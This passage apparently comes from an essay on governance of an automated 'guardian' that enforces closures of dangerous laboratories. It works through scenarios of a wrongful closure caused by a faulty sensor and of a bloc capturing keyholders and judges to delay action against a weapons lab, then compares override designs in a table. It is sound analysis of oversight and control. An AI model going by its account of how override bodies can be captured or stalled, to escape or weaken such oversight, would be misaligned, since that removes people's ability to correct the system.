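- *Hour 20:* The inspectors send samples to two laboratories that the guardian doesn't control.
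- *Hour 90:* Both laboratories report an ordinary vaccine strain, which a faulty sensor had misread.
- *Hour 168:* The panel reverses the ruling and halts all others that rely on the same sensor. The machines unlock the building.

The community loses six and a half days of production but keeps its virus stocks, which the guardian had planned to burn on the tenth day. With a slower panel, it would have lost more production but still kept the stocks. If each judge has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of the seven will be wrong about 0.3% of the time. The risk is much higher if someone can swap the samples before they reach the two laboratories.

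Now suppose the laboratory is making a weapon, and a bloc of five rich communities wants to protect it. Three keyholders and four of the twelve judges owe the bloc favours.

- *Hour 1:* The three keyholders halt the closure, and the machines stop at the fence.
- *Hour 8:* The duty judge is one of the four, and extends the halt to the full 72 hours.
- *Hour 30:* The bloc wins two more votes with trade concessions and suspends all enforcement for five days. Inspectors from the other communities take over the searches at the fence.
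- *Hour 73:* The limit on halting this ruling runs out, but the machines still can't act because of the general suspension.
- *Hour 110:* The inspectors publish tests that show an altered virus.
- *Hour 150:* Renewing the suspension takes eight votes. The bloc loses one of its new partners and gets only six, so the machines lock the building.
- *Hour 200:* The panel includes two of the bloc's judges. It upholds the ruling by five votes to two and approves the burning.

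The bloc has delayed the closure by about five days, since the machines would otherwise have locked the building by hour 24. In that time, somebody could have carried a vial past the inspectors, and the other communities went without enforcement. Letting inspectors seal the building by hand during a general suspension would reduce the danger, if they had enough police. If the lottery had put all four of the bloc's judges on the panel, which it rarely does, they could have reversed the ruling permanently. With nine votes, the bloc could legalise the weapon.

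### Comparing the designs

The combination limits how long any one group can block a justified ruling, but it has more rules for people to exploit. It also depends on separate appointments, because if one bloc chose everyone, the combination would be about as easy to capture as a single council. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence, not measurements. They assume that the court and the council can only stop the guardian, that the communities need nine of twelve votes, and that the founders keep sole control.

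| Design | Speed | Risk of wrongful override | Risk of missed override | Risk of capture | Danger of becoming sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Hours to pause, weeks or more to decide | Low to medium | Medium, since someone must complain | Medium, through appointments and funding | Low to medium, depending on how vague the rules are |
| Supermajority of communities | Days or weeks | Low, unless a large bloc forms | High, especially for unpopular communities | Medium, through stable alliances | Medium, since it can also change the rules |
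| Council of keyholders | Hours | Medium | Medium, since members may be absent or deceived | Medium to high, since there are few people to bribe or threaten | Low, but high if it can change the software |
| Founding states or builders | Hours | High when their allies are accused | High for communities they don't favour | High, since one interest may already control them | High |
| Combination | Hours to pause, about a week to decide | Medium for short pauses, low for reversals | Low to medium | Low to medium with separate appointments, high without | Low, unless one bloc controls several bodies |
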